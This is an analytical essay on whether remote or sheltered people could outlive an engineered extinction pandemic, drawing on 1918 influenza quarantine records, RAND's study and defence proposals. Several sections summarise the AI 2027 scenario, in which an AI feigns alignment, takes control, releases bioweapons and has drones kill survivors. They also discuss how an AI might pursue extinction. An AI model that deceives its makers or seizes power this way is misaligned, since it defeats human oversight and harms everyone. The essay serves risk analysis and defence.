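# Could isolated or sheltered people survive an engineered pandemic meant to kill everyone?

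## The claim that a pandemic could leave no one alive

Human extinction by disease means an outbreak that kills everyone. Most discussion of the subject concerns engineered pathogens, which are disease agents that someone has deliberately altered or built. Some people are always hard to reach, and anyone who claims that a pandemic could end humanity has to account for all of them. They include crews at sea, small teams wintering at Antarctic stations, islanders who live days by ship from the nearest port, a few peoples who avoid all contact with outsiders, and governments and households that keep bunkers.

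### The 2030 passage of *AI 2027*

One of the best-known recent versions of the claim is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds AI systems far more capable than people. In the "race" ending, one of two, the company keeps developing its AI, which only pretends to share its makers' goals and ends up in charge.

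The AI does not kill people until it has stopped needing them. By the end of 2028, OpenBrain's most advanced system, Agent-5, directs factories that produce a million new robots a month. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival persuade their governments to replace both of them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to serve both countries and everyone else. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two AIs and inherits their aims. By early 2030, its robot economy has filled the industrial zones set aside for it and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it builds around human settlements, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

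Then people get in the way of Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect "almost everyone", and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival.

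Even in this story, the pathogens do not kill everyone. Some people survive the outbreak, and the drones then kill them, which the story covers in half a sentence.

The pace of AI research in 2026 bears on the story's dates, but it is no evidence about whether a pathogen could reach a submarine. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, suggested at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of its pace. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the amount by which AI was speeding up AI progress was five months ahead of the story, provided that an estimate by the research group METR is right. That condition matters because, as Mother Jones reported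 in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the developer Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, and OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models.

### What counts as extinction

Extinction means that no humans are left alive anywhere. A collapse leaves survivors, even if they are few and it destroys all states, trade and industry. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would be a collapse because 82 million people would still be alive.

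Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, drew the line in the same place when his team studied whether AI could wipe out humanity. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that they did not count societal collapse as extinction. Other writers use such terms more loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) separates the time until AIs are visibly in charge from the time until every person is physically dead. It also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who complains that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for total extinction while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Losing all say over the future would be terrible for the eight billion people alive, but it would not make humanity extinct.

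A pandemic could also cause extinction long after it ends. Suppose twenty people survive but have too few children, and the last of the group dies sixty years later. The pandemic would still have caused total extinction. Much of the argument about isolated groups concerns this kind of delayed extinction.

One of two cases in *AI 2027* that test the definition is the store of brain scans. A footnote to the passage reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The idea is that if a sufficiently good copy of a brain preserves the person, then nearly everyone the robots scanned is in storage, not dead. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy could be the same person, but the definition doesn't depend on the answer, because a file in a memory bank is not a living human, whoever it may preserve. If the AI later revived some of the scans in living human bodies, the extinction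 would have proved reversible, but it would still have happened, because there would have been a gap with no living humans.

The harder case is the story's bioengineered human-like creatures, which by 2035 sit in imitation offices and approve of everything they see, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives. The story says they are to humans what corgis are to wolves. Many zoologists class the dog as a subspecies of wolf, so the creatures might count as human on a purely biological reading. Whether humans went extinct depends on where the creatures came from. If Consensus-1 bred them from living captives, the human line never broke and total extinction did not occur by the letter of the definition, though few people would call that survival in any sense they care about. If it built them from stored genomes after the last person died, extinction came first. The story points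 to the second reading when it calls the stored genomes and scans the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". On either reading, the creatures exist because the AI chose to make them, so they are no evidence that anyone could have escaped.

### Why almost everyone is not everyone

Epidemiologists describe the toll of an outbreak with a few basic quantities. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects in a given population. The outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies away if it is below one. It depends on the pathogen and on how people live and mix, so the same disease can have different reproduction numbers in a crowded city and a village. The share infected is the fraction of the population that catches the disease over the whole outbreak. The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die.

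With a population of N people, a share infected of a and an infection fatality rate of f, the number left alive is

N × (1 − a × f).

Vermeer uses a hypothetical pathogen that is 99.99% lethal and finds that more than 800,000 people would live. With a world population of 8.2 billion and every single person infected, the formula gives 820,000. Each further nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten:

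| Share of all people who die | People left alive out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.999999% | 82 |
| 99.99999999% | fewer than one, on average |

Total extinction is the last row of that table, at a fatality rate of ten nines (99.99999999%). Nobody could measure a fatality rate that precisely, and a small failure at any stage would leave far more survivors than the rate implies. If just 1% of people never caught the 99.99% lethal pathogen, almost 83 million would survive, including about 812,000 who caught it and lived and 82 million who were never infected. At this end of the scale, the share of people infected affects the number of survivors far more than further increases in lethality do.

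A more contagious disease infects a larger share, but contagiousness alone does not bring the share to 100%. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and nobody changes their behaviour or catches the disease twice. The share infected then solves the equation

a = 1 − e^(−R × a),

where R is the reproduction number at the start, before anyone is immune. A reproduction number of 3 gives a share infected of about 94%, and 5 gives 99.3%. At 10, which is very high, the model gives 99.995%, and some 370,000 people out of 8.2 billion still never catch the disease, purely by luck.

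That model overstates the spread, because people do not mix at random. A submarine crew that dived before the outbreak began is a separate population until it opens the hatch, so the reproduction number ashore does not apply to it. The 820,000 is therefore only a starting point. Survivors of the infection would be scattered thinly. At 99.99% deaths, a city of a million would have about a hundred and a town of ten thousand would have one. People whom the disease never reaches tend to be in groups that already live together and have stores and working equipment. The case for human survival rests mainly on these groups.

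### The survivor argument

The case that a pandemic alone would not end humanity has five premises:

1. Some group escapes infection.
2. It outlasts the danger.
3. It is large and mixed enough to reproduce.
4. It can feed itself.
5. Nothing else kills it.

If all five premises hold for even one group, humanity survives. Several small groups that find each other afterwards can count as one, such as a crew of men on a ship and a mixed community on an island. It is harder to show that a pandemic could kill everyone, because at least one premise must fail for every group on Earth, though it need not be the same one each time. A submarine crew might avoid the disease but then have nowhere to grow food, while a farming island might have all the food it needs but catch the disease from a supply ship.

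Anyone who denies that some group would escape infection has to show that the pathogen would reach people who have no contact with carriers, or that it would reach them before their isolation began. Showing that the disease is very contagious is not enough. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but he calls the communities that would isolate themselves the key limitation on such a plan. Isolation offers less protection in *AI 2027*, because the pathogens spread silently and nobody has a reason to isolate until it is too late. That leaves only people who were already cut off for some other reason, which is presumably why *AI 2027* mentions bunkers and submarines. The claim that a pandemic would kill "almost everyone" still accepts that some people would escape.

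A group can outlast the pandemic only if it can stay apart for longer than the world outside stays infectious. Hunger, illness or a broken machine could drive the group out early, and living carriers, animals or contaminated places could prolong the danger outside. To show that no one would survive, one would have to show that the danger lasts longer than every group that escaped can stay apart. The claim would also be stronger if survivors could not tell when it was safe to come out, since leaving even a month too early would expose them to the disease. There is no obvious limit to how long peoples who live permanently without outside supplies can stay apart, so one would have to argue that the disease eventually reaches them.

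Raw totals are most misleading when judging whether a group is large and mixed enough to reproduce, because they don't show whether survivors can reach one another. Vermeer suggests that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and 820,000 is far above that. But those 820,000 could be the population of one large region that the disease missed, or they could be scattered individuals with no working telephones. To deny this premise, one must show that each surviving group is too small, too old or too unbalanced between the sexes, and that distance keeps the groups from joining up while their members can still have children.

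Isolated groups differ in whether they can feed themselves. Antarctic stations and submarines depend on deliveries, so their people would have to travel somewhere they could farm or fish, and learn to do it, before their supplies ran out. Islanders and forest peoples who already feed themselves would not face that deadline. Someone who doubts that anyone would survive can make a strong case that the station staff and submarine crews would starve, but must also explain why subsistence farmers would. That would probably take some damage to land, sea or climate in addition to the disease.

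The remaining possibility is that something else kills the group. An accident or a local famine could wipe out one small settlement, but the sceptic needs a common cause that could wipe out all of them. In *AI 2027*, that cause is the drones, which would have to find and kill every group that the disease missed. A less discussed cause in the same scenario is the robot economy, which keeps growing until it has rebuilt the surface of the Earth, so a hidden community would lose its land even if no drone found it. Vermeer's team likewise concluded that an AI seeking human extinction would need to keep operating after society began to collapse, because killing everyone would take follow-up action. Without such an actor, the claim that a pandemic could leave no one alive depends on the other four premises.

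Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, did this sort of checking on *AI 2027*, going through the AI's tools one by one, and judged its victory "far from a slam dunk". *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of, and that in the story AIs allied against humanity would supply the defences Buterin relies on. This is a serious objection to using the survivor argument to show that humanity could withstand a hostile superintelligence. It doesn't affect the first four premises, because an unknown better method would be an additional cause of death, and the claim being tested is that a pandemic alone could kill everyone.

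## Why past pandemics never reached every group

The survivor argument assumes that some group escapes infection. The hardest modern test of that assumption is the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920, which killed at least 50 million people. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that it spread to the most isolated communities on Earth and infected nearly every human alive. Other researchers have found exceptions, mostly on islands and in small towns that shut themselves off, but few of these places avoided infection permanently.

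### How a disease fails to arrive

Influenza reaches a new place when someone carries it there while still infectious. People with influenza recover or die within weeks, so on a long enough voyage the virus runs out of people to infect and dies out before the ship arrives. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) uses three days as the typical gap between one case and the next. At that rate, an infection that passed through a crew of 20 one person at a time would last about two months. Real outbreaks in cramped quarters are usually faster. On a New Zealand troopship with 1,217 people aboard, illness peaked three days after the ship left Sierra Leone in August 1918 (*Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918*).

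On a sailing ship that took months to cross an ocean, a disease could die out before the ship arrived. Steamships were faster and gave it less time to do so. The mail steamer Sonoma reached Pago Pago, the port of American Samoa, from San Francisco on 3 November 1918. Fourteen people had fallen ill on the way, one had died and two still had symptoms of pneumonia (McLane, 2013, *Paradise Locked*).

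Outbreaks die out on land too. On average, each case infects R × s others, where R is the reproduction number at the start and s is the share of people who can still catch the disease. The outbreak shrinks once s drops below 1/R. If R is 3, that happens once two-thirds of people are immune. A large country has enough births to keep the disease going at a low level, but a small island does not. American Samoa had about 8,000 people. At a birth rate of 40 per 1,000 a year, an island that size gains about 320 susceptible babies a year, or about six a week, in scattered villages. Epidemiologists call the smallest population that can sustain a disease without new introductions its critical community size. For measles, it is a few hundred thousand people.

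Once an outbreak has burned out on an island, it can no longer spread to neighbouring islands, although it ends too late to help the people who have already caught the disease.

A place that has never had the disease is safe for as long as nobody brings it in, so the number of arrivals matters a great deal. Suppose that each arriving ship has a chance p of bringing the infection ashore, independently of the others, and that n ships arrive while the disease is circulating elsewhere. The chance that none of them brings it ashore is

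(1 − p)^n.

Pago Pago received 65 vessels from overseas ports in 1913. If an island receives 60 ships a year and each has a 5% chance of bringing in the disease, the island has only about a 5% chance of getting through the year uninfected. With two ships a year, it has a 90% chance. An island can also close its port or hold arrivals in quarantine. If quarantine stops nine out of ten infections, the busy island's chance of staying uninfected rises to 74% for one year, but is only about 41% over three years. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show why even good quarantine tends to delay a disease rather than keep it out permanently.

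### Eleven jurisdictions in the South Pacific

The most systematic comparison of quarantines in 1918 is by McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. They searched medical databases and government archives for records of border control and found usable information on 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions. They called a quarantine strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. Four places met that standard. American Samoa held people for five days, and the Australian mainland and Tasmania held them for seven. People bound for New Caledonia were also held for seven days, but by Australia, before their ships left Australian ports.

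| Jurisdiction | Border control | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict | 0.81 |
| Australian mainland | strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict | under 10 |
| Fiji | partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial | 190 |
| New Zealand | none | 7.4 |
| Guam | none | 45 |
| Nauru | none | 160 |
| Western Samoa | none | 220 |
| Tonga | none | 840 as printed, probably 84 |

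The figure for Tonga in the paper's chart caption cannot be right. It would mean that 84% of Tongans died, yet the paper's text calls Western Samoa's loss of 19–22% the worst of any country or territory. McLane's doctoral thesis, *Setting a Barricade against the East Wind* (2013), puts Tonga's loss at 4–8%. *Influenza Epidemic*, a January 1919 newspaper cable in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reports an estimate of 8%. The caption most likely has an extra zero after 84. The error matters because 84% would be by far the closest that influenza has come to wiping out a country.

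All four strict quarantines delayed influenza. It reached the Australian mainland in January 1919, three months after it reached New Zealand, and Tasmania that August. New Caledonia stayed free of it until July 1921. Partial quarantine, which let passengers without symptoms land at once, failed in Fiji and Tahiti, as one would expect, because people can pass on influenza for a day or two before they feel ill.

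The link between quarantine and low death rates is less certain, because the comparison covers only eleven places, which differed in wealth, crowding and past exposure to influenza. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still lost a smaller share of its people than Guam or Fiji. *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (2012) gives death rates there of 4.2% for Māori and 0.5% for Europeans, so the national rate depends heavily on the proportions of Māori and Europeans in the population. McLeod and colleagues also suggest that the virus may have weakened by the time it reached the places that had delayed its arrival, though they found little good data to support this. They doubt that remoteness alone explains the delays, because few remote places in the Pacific escaped the virus.

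One account identifies only one area of the South Pacific with no reported arrival of influenza between 1918 and 1922, the Lau and Yasawa islands on the outer edges of Fiji. Shanks and Brundage (2012), in *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic*, give a longer list. They think extreme isolation probably protected the New Hebrides, the Solomon Islands and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands in 1918–1919. But they warn that record-keeping on small islands was patchy and nobody could test for the virus, so some islands that seem to have escaped may have had unrecorded outbreaks.

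### The two Samoas

The Samoan islands provided something close to a controlled experiment on quarantine. The United States Navy governed the eastern islands, and New Zealand had occupied the larger western ones since 1914. The two territories are about 50 kilometres apart. Their people shared a language and a religion, intermarried, and sailed between the territories for funerals and other ceremonies.

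On 7 November 1918 the steamer Talune arrived at Apia, the port of Western Samoa, from Auckland with influenza on board. Officials in Fiji had quarantined the ship, but those in Apia let sick passengers ashore, according to NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa*. The Apia officials had received no warning by wireless, and McLane adds that the captain had told sick passengers and crew to hide their illness to avoid delay at the port. DigitalNZ's *The 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Samoa and the Wider Pacific* estimates that about 8,500 people died, or 22% of the population. Food shortages and a lack of medical care added to the toll.

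In Pago Pago, the naval commandant, John Poyer, had read about the pandemic in newspapers brought by ship and in daily radio bulletins. At the end of October, without orders from Washington, he put all arriving ships under quarantine. On the Sonoma, the first ship to test the quarantine, medical staff isolated the two patients with pneumonia, held the passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days and kept everyone else on board. Nobody ashore caught the disease. On 23 November, after reports of mass deaths in Apia, Poyer imposed a complete quarantine on vessels from Western Samoa. When the governor there, Robert Logan, sent a boat with mail for San Francisco, Poyer met it outside the harbour and spoke to its master from two boat-lengths away. He refused to let the mail be transferred without five days' quarantine, so the boat took it back.

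The official port was easier to control than the rest of the coast, because Samoans had canoes that could cross between the islands and land on any beach. Shanks and Brundage note that people from Western Samoa used them to flee towards American Samoa. The Navy had too few men to watch the coast, so local chiefs organised patrols that stopped boats from landing and sent them to Pago Pago for quarantine. McLane believes that a single missed landing could have undone the effort. Unlike other governors, Poyer had hardly any trade to protect and ruled almost without supervision. In Fiji, by contrast, colonial doctors played down the danger and faced commercial pressure to keep the ports open.

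No one in American Samoa died of influenza during the pandemic. Sources disagree about when the virus first arrived. McLeod and colleagues say it came in 1920 and caused no recorded deaths. Shanks and Brundage date its arrival to 1926, when at least a quarter of the islanders fell ill and about one in 1,000 died. McLane mentions both outbreaks but treats the first as unproven, since no one could identify strains at the time. His reference for it is an earlier dissertation by McLeod, so the case for 1920 is weaker than two separate sources would make it. On either date, about 8,000 people within sight of the worst outbreak in the world avoided it for well over a year while ships kept calling. The quarantine was still in force in mid-1920.

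### Towns that shut themselves off

In *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*, Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006) searched more than 300 official reports and over 1,400 newspaper and journal articles for US communities that had come through the autumn of 1918 almost unharmed. They chose six places with few or no cases and at most one death, and added Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania, which had many cases but no deaths.

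The two communities that most clearly escaped were a naval training station and a mining town. The station was on Yerba Buena, an island of about 6,000 people in San Francisco Bay. The Navy closed the island from 23 September to 21 November, and it had no cases in that time. Gunnison, a town of 1,329 people in the Colorado mountains, closed itself and the surrounding county from 31 October to 20 January. The town had no cases, while the rest of the county had two, one of them fatal. The researchers call this approach protective sequestration, in which a healthy community bars its members from leaving, turns most visitors away and quarantines any it lets in.

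Most of the other communities said to have escaped still had cases. Princeton University had 68 among its students, a school for the blind in Pittsburgh had 12, and Bryn Mawr had 110 in a community of 465. Apart from Yerba Buena and the town of Gunnison, only a tuberculosis sanatorium in New York State had none. In an ordinary epidemic, a college with many cases and no deaths has done well. But if the disease had killed nearly everyone who caught it, Bryn Mawr would have lost about a quarter of its people, so only the places without cases support the idea that a group could avoid such a pandemic.

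The study is also limited because the team picked communities for their good results. The team did not count the towns that closed their roads and caught influenza anyway, so nobody can work out from the study how often sequestration succeeds. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the measures saved any of the communities, although they find the case strongest for Yerba Buena. Fletcher, a Vermont village of 737 people with two cases, took no special measures and may have been lucky. The team calls the escapes "provisional" for this reason on its project page, the University of Michigan's *1918 Influenza Escape Communities*.

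More places in Alaska tried to keep influenza out, and some failed. Khakurel and colleagues used newspapers, government records and death certificates to follow 14 local units through the territory's first wave, from October 1918 to January 1919. Eight of them reported no deaths from influenza or pneumonia. These eight had closed their trails and posted armed guards at quarantine stations, for 14 to 110 days. The largest was Fairbanks, with about 3,500 people, where health officers examined residents and gave those who passed a band to wear. Several Alaska Native villages, including Elim and White Mountain, also protected themselves with voluntary quarantines.

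Quarantine failed to protect Cape Nome. When the last steamship of the season arrived on 20 October, officials quarantined its passengers but released them three days later because none had symptoms. Deaths began in early November and reached 334 in a district of about 3,900 people. The evidence about the other Alaskan communities that escaped is limited, because the study counts only deaths, and so could have missed a mild outbreak, and covers only the first wave. A second wave began in May 1919, but the researchers found too little evidence about quarantines in that wave to say how those communities fared.

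### When the disease came later

Many places that avoided the pandemic still had influenza within a few years, and how many people died depended a good deal on where they lived. Shanks and Brundage compared six Pacific islands and island groups that the main wave had missed. In New Caledonia, the outbreak of 1921 made about 80% of the indigenous population and 42% of the Europeans ill, but only 34 people died out of 33,000. American Samoa's outbreak of 1926 was similarly mild. The four most isolated islands did much worse:

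- On Rotuma, which had stopped all shipping from November 1918 to February 1919, influenza and pneumonia killed 3.8% of the population in 1927–1928 and another 1.9% in 1947–1948.
- On Niue, where few outsiders came before the island got an airfield in the Second World War, 2,351 people caught influenza in 1944 and 129 died, about 4% of all residents.
- On Jaluit, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, an epidemic in 1931 killed 8.6%.
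- On Yule Island, off Papua, the share of people who died each year rose from its usual 3% to as much as 6.8% in epidemic years.

So these islands still suffered losses even though they missed the pandemic. Shanks and Brundage argue that people there had met fewer kinds of respiratory infection, so their immune systems coped badly with a new one. Niue's later history fits this, since its epidemics between 1976 and 1983 infected more than 30% of the population but killed very few people. Improved medical care could also explain some of the drop in deaths.

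The mild outbreaks are harder to explain. Shanks and Brundage suspected that a different, less dangerous virus reached American Samoa in 1926. In *The unusually diverse mortality patterns in the Pacific region*, Shanks, Wilson and colleagues (2018) count New Caledonia's 1921 outbreak as part of the pandemic and think one strain probably affected all the islands. If so, a milder strain cannot explain why about 1 in 1,000 people died in New Caledonia, compared with 160 in 1,000 earlier in French Polynesia. In *Host and viral genetic diversity can help explain mortality*, Tarantola, Horwood and colleagues disagree with parts of that account and give more weight to genetic differences among both people and viruses.

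Measles shows the danger of isolation more clearly, because its rash makes old diagnoses more reliable. When it first reached Rotuma in 1911, about 16% of the people died. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks) reports that first outbreaks elsewhere in the Pacific killed up to a quarter of the population, including healthy young adults. One reason so many died was that too many adults fell ill at once, leaving few to look after the sick. Death rates later fell too quickly for natural selection to explain, and the paper's mathematical models suggest that isolation itself had made them high. Where measles keeps coming back, most adults are immune because they had it as children, but after decades without it almost nobody is immune.

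Even so, these epidemics left most of the islanders alive. Losses of 16% or 22% are catastrophic, but a population can recover from them. Some small communities nearly disappeared in 1918. Influenza killed half the people in some Australian Aboriginal communities, according to *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region*, and over 90% in some places in Alaska. A disease that kills a few percent of people worldwide can therefore kill almost everyone in a small group, particularly when no one is well enough to fetch food or keep a fire going.

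Several Pacific island countries also delayed COVID-19 by closing their borders in early 2020, which prevented any spread among their residents for about two years or longer. The disease began to spread in Kiribati in January 2022, Tonga in February, Samoa in March, the Federated States of Micronesia in July, the Marshall Islands in August and Tuvalu in November. The outbreak in Kiribati followed a single charter flight from Fiji on which 36 of the 54 passengers tested positive after landing. The delay helped because vaccines had existed for more than a year by then, whereas islanders in 1918 had no vaccine to wait for.

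### Would a delay be enough?

Delaying infection is enough only if the delay outlasts the danger outside, and some of the 1918 closures were far too short. The Yerba Buena naval station reopened after two months, but the pandemic was still spreading in the Pacific in 1921. If the virus had killed everyone it infected, the station would have needed to stay closed for years and feed 6,000 people throughout. American Samoa and New Caledonia kept the virus out for much longer, but both still received goods from an outside world that was functioning.

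However, the later epidemics understate how much remoteness would protect people in a pandemic that killed nearly everyone. Influenza reached Jaluit in 1931 and Niue in the 1940s because most of humanity had survived 1918 and went on sailing ships and building airfields. A pandemic that killed nearly everyone would also stop the traffic that spread it. The main exception would be refugees, like those who set out from Western Samoa by canoe, but they could only reach places near an infected population, and only while some of them were well enough to travel. Remote islands such as Lau would therefore be safer than a mainland town such as Gunnison.

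Warning made a large difference in 1918. Poyer had newspaper reports of the disease, Gunnison followed its spread west, and Alaska's governor heard of it in late September. Apia had no word from Auckland and lost a fifth of its people. Because the deliberate quarantines depended on warning, they are weak evidence about silent pathogens like those in *AI 2027*, and unplanned escapes such as those of Lau and Yasawa are better evidence.

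Nobody was trying to infect these places. Influenza spread through trade and travel, so an island with few visitors had a good chance of escaping it. The captain of the Talune brought the disease past the port officials at Apia even though he only wanted to avoid a delay. If someone wanted to infect an island, the number of ships that normally call there would be a poor guide to its chances of avoiding infection.

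## What an engineered pathogen would change

The biologist Kevin Esvelt told the 80,000 Hours podcast that deliberate pandemics worried him in particular because "nature is not trying to kill us." Someone who builds a pathogen can look for weak points in people's defences and combine several attacks, whereas a natural outbreak could do this only by chance. The escapes from the 1918 flu are therefore weaker evidence about an engineered pathogen than about a natural one.

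How much an engineered pathogen would reduce people's chance of survival depends on what its builder changed. It could kill more of the people it infects, infect more people, or stay dangerous for longer than a natural pathogen. Each change would kill different people who would otherwise have survived.

### Lethality, reach and persistence

Lethality is the infection fatality rate. Reach is the share of all people, including those in places outsiders rarely visit, who catch the disease. Persistence is how long the danger lasts outside, in human carriers, animals or the environment.

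| A pathogen with more... | would kill more of the people who... | but would still miss people who... |
|---|---|---|
| lethality | catch the disease and would otherwise recover | never catch it |
| reach | live far away or isolate too late | catch it and recover |
| persistence | come out of isolation too early | can stay apart indefinitely, or are immune |

The formula for the number of survivors, N × (1 − a × f), counts two groups: N × (1 − a) people who never catch the disease, and N × a × (1 − f) who catch it and live. If the disease kills everyone who catches it, the second group disappears but the first stays the same size. If such a disease infected 99.9% of people, 8.2 million would survive. The same number would survive a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.9% of them, but they would be scattered individuals with resistant bodies instead of whole communities that the disease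 had missed.

How long the pathogen persists matters because people who avoided the outbreak have to come out eventually. Suppose the danger keeps renewing itself, so that everyone living outside has a 10% chance each year of catching a fatal infection. After ten years, 35% of them would be alive, and after fifty years only 0.5%. If the risk instead started at 10% but halved every year, as it might if contaminated places slowly became safe, about 81% would never catch the disease, however long they lived outside.

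A permanent danger of infection would not necessarily cause extinction, because births could make up for some of the deaths. A community that would otherwise grow by 2% a year could survive an infection that killed 1% of its people annually, but not one that killed 10%.

High lethality can limit how far a natural disease spreads. People who fall gravely ill within a day have little time to infect others, and their neighbours notice and keep away. A long delay between infection and illness removes much of this limit, but it doesn't make the disease better able to infect people who have no contact with carriers.

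### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change in turn, and worked out what an AI would have to do at each step.

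The resulting report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, is more cautious about pathogens than the magazine article, which calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. In the terms used here, the team thought lethality could be close to 100% and reach could be fast and global, but an AI would still have to take further action against isolated groups.

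The team was more confident that certain greenhouse gases posed an extinction threat. If someone made enough of them, the whole planet could become too hot to live on, and the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Isolated communities could not escape the heat, whereas an ordinary contagious disease has no comparable effect on people it never reaches.

The report also suggests that the pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if someone followed the pandemic with nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. But a disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people, nearly 7,000 for each of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, living in far more than 12,000 places. Vermeer's own article argues that people are too numerous and dispersed for nuclear weapons to hit them all directly. Fewer survivors would make that easier, but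 many of them would be in villages and on islands, where a warhead would kill the fewest people.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity, objects to the whole method. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), it argues that the team had no reason to limit a superintelligent AI to three weapons, and that an AI could take control without killing everyone, then kill the rest by any means and over any length of time. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. This is a reasonable criticism of the report as a study of AI risk. On this argument, though, extinction would depend on what the AI did after taking control, and a pandemic might play no part in it.

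Vermeer and his co-authors thought it plausible that various human actors could one day carry out an attack with a novel pathogen. AI that made this easier would raise the chance of a terrible pandemic, perhaps by a lot. But evidence about AI models' knowledge of biology cannot settle whether the disease could then infect people on an island that receives no visitors.

### Pandemics that nobody notices

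Esvelt and three colleagues distinguish fast pandemics from ones that spread unnoticed in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In a fast, or "Wildfire", pandemic, a lethal and very contagious respiratory disease causes so many essential workers to die or refuse to go to work that supplies of food, water and power fail and policing breaks down. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus spreads for years with few symptoms, much as HIV did, and infects most of humanity before it causes severe harm.

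According to the paper, rapid vaccines and ordinary N95 masks would probably fail against both kinds of pandemic. For a Wildfire pandemic, the paper proposes giving essential workers far better protective equipment while everyone else stays at home. Once there is enough equipment for the whole population, people can eliminate the virus place by place. The paper warns of societal collapse but does not claim that either kind of pandemic would kill everyone.

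A Wildfire pandemic would be impossible to hide, and anyone with a radio would hear of it within days. Many remote communities would then close their roads, as Gunnison did in 1918, though some would be too late.

With a Stealth pandemic, the roadblocks would go up years after the virus had arrived. The delay would also make part-time isolation less protective. A crew that has been at sea since before the first infection is safe from a disease that causes no symptoms for two months, but if the symptoms take three years to appear, the crew will probably have been home and caught it. The people most likely to escape would be those who had no contact with outsiders for the whole period, and there are far fewer of them.

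However, a long delay before symptoms gives people more time to discover the infection. If someone had a 5% chance each month of spotting the new virus, it would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed for two months, but only a 16% chance for three years. The 5% is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on whether anyone is looking. Esvelt and his colleagues want laboratories to look continuously, using deep metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without knowing beforehand what to search for. They add that people would also have to believe the experts, which could be difficult while hardly anyone was ill.

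Even discovering the pathogen late would save some people. Those still uninfected could isolate, and researchers would have some time to find a treatment for the infected.

The pathogens in *AI 2027* spread silently, then kill within hours once a chemical spray triggers them. This avoids the usual conflict between spreading quietly and killing quickly, but it gives people another chance to escape, because infected people die in the way the story describes only if the spray also reaches them. If it reaches a share s of the infected, the share of humanity that dies is a × s × f, which is at most a × f. The story does not describe what happens to infected people whom the spray misses.

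### Buterin's defences and Kokotajlo's replies

Vitalik Buterin doubts that the infection would stay hidden for long enough. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the story's AI progress for the sake of argument and asks why only the attacker benefits from it. In the story, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that they should then also have much better defences against infection.

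Buterin starts with technologies already in development in 2025. Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. People would learn from passive tests within hours that they were infected, and continuous sequencing would detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. New treatments would strengthen people's immune systems. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, prompt quarantine by three and a modest immune boost by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough by his estimate to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

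An engineered disease might be more contagious than measles. If its reproduction number started at 30, a factor of 18 would reduce it to about 1.7, so the disease would still spread. By the simple epidemic model, it would infect about 68% of people instead of nearly everyone, and about 2.6 billion would escape infection. This result relies on guesses about the three factors and assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment. If those assumptions hold, even defences far short of perfect would prevent one outbreak from causing anything close to extinction.

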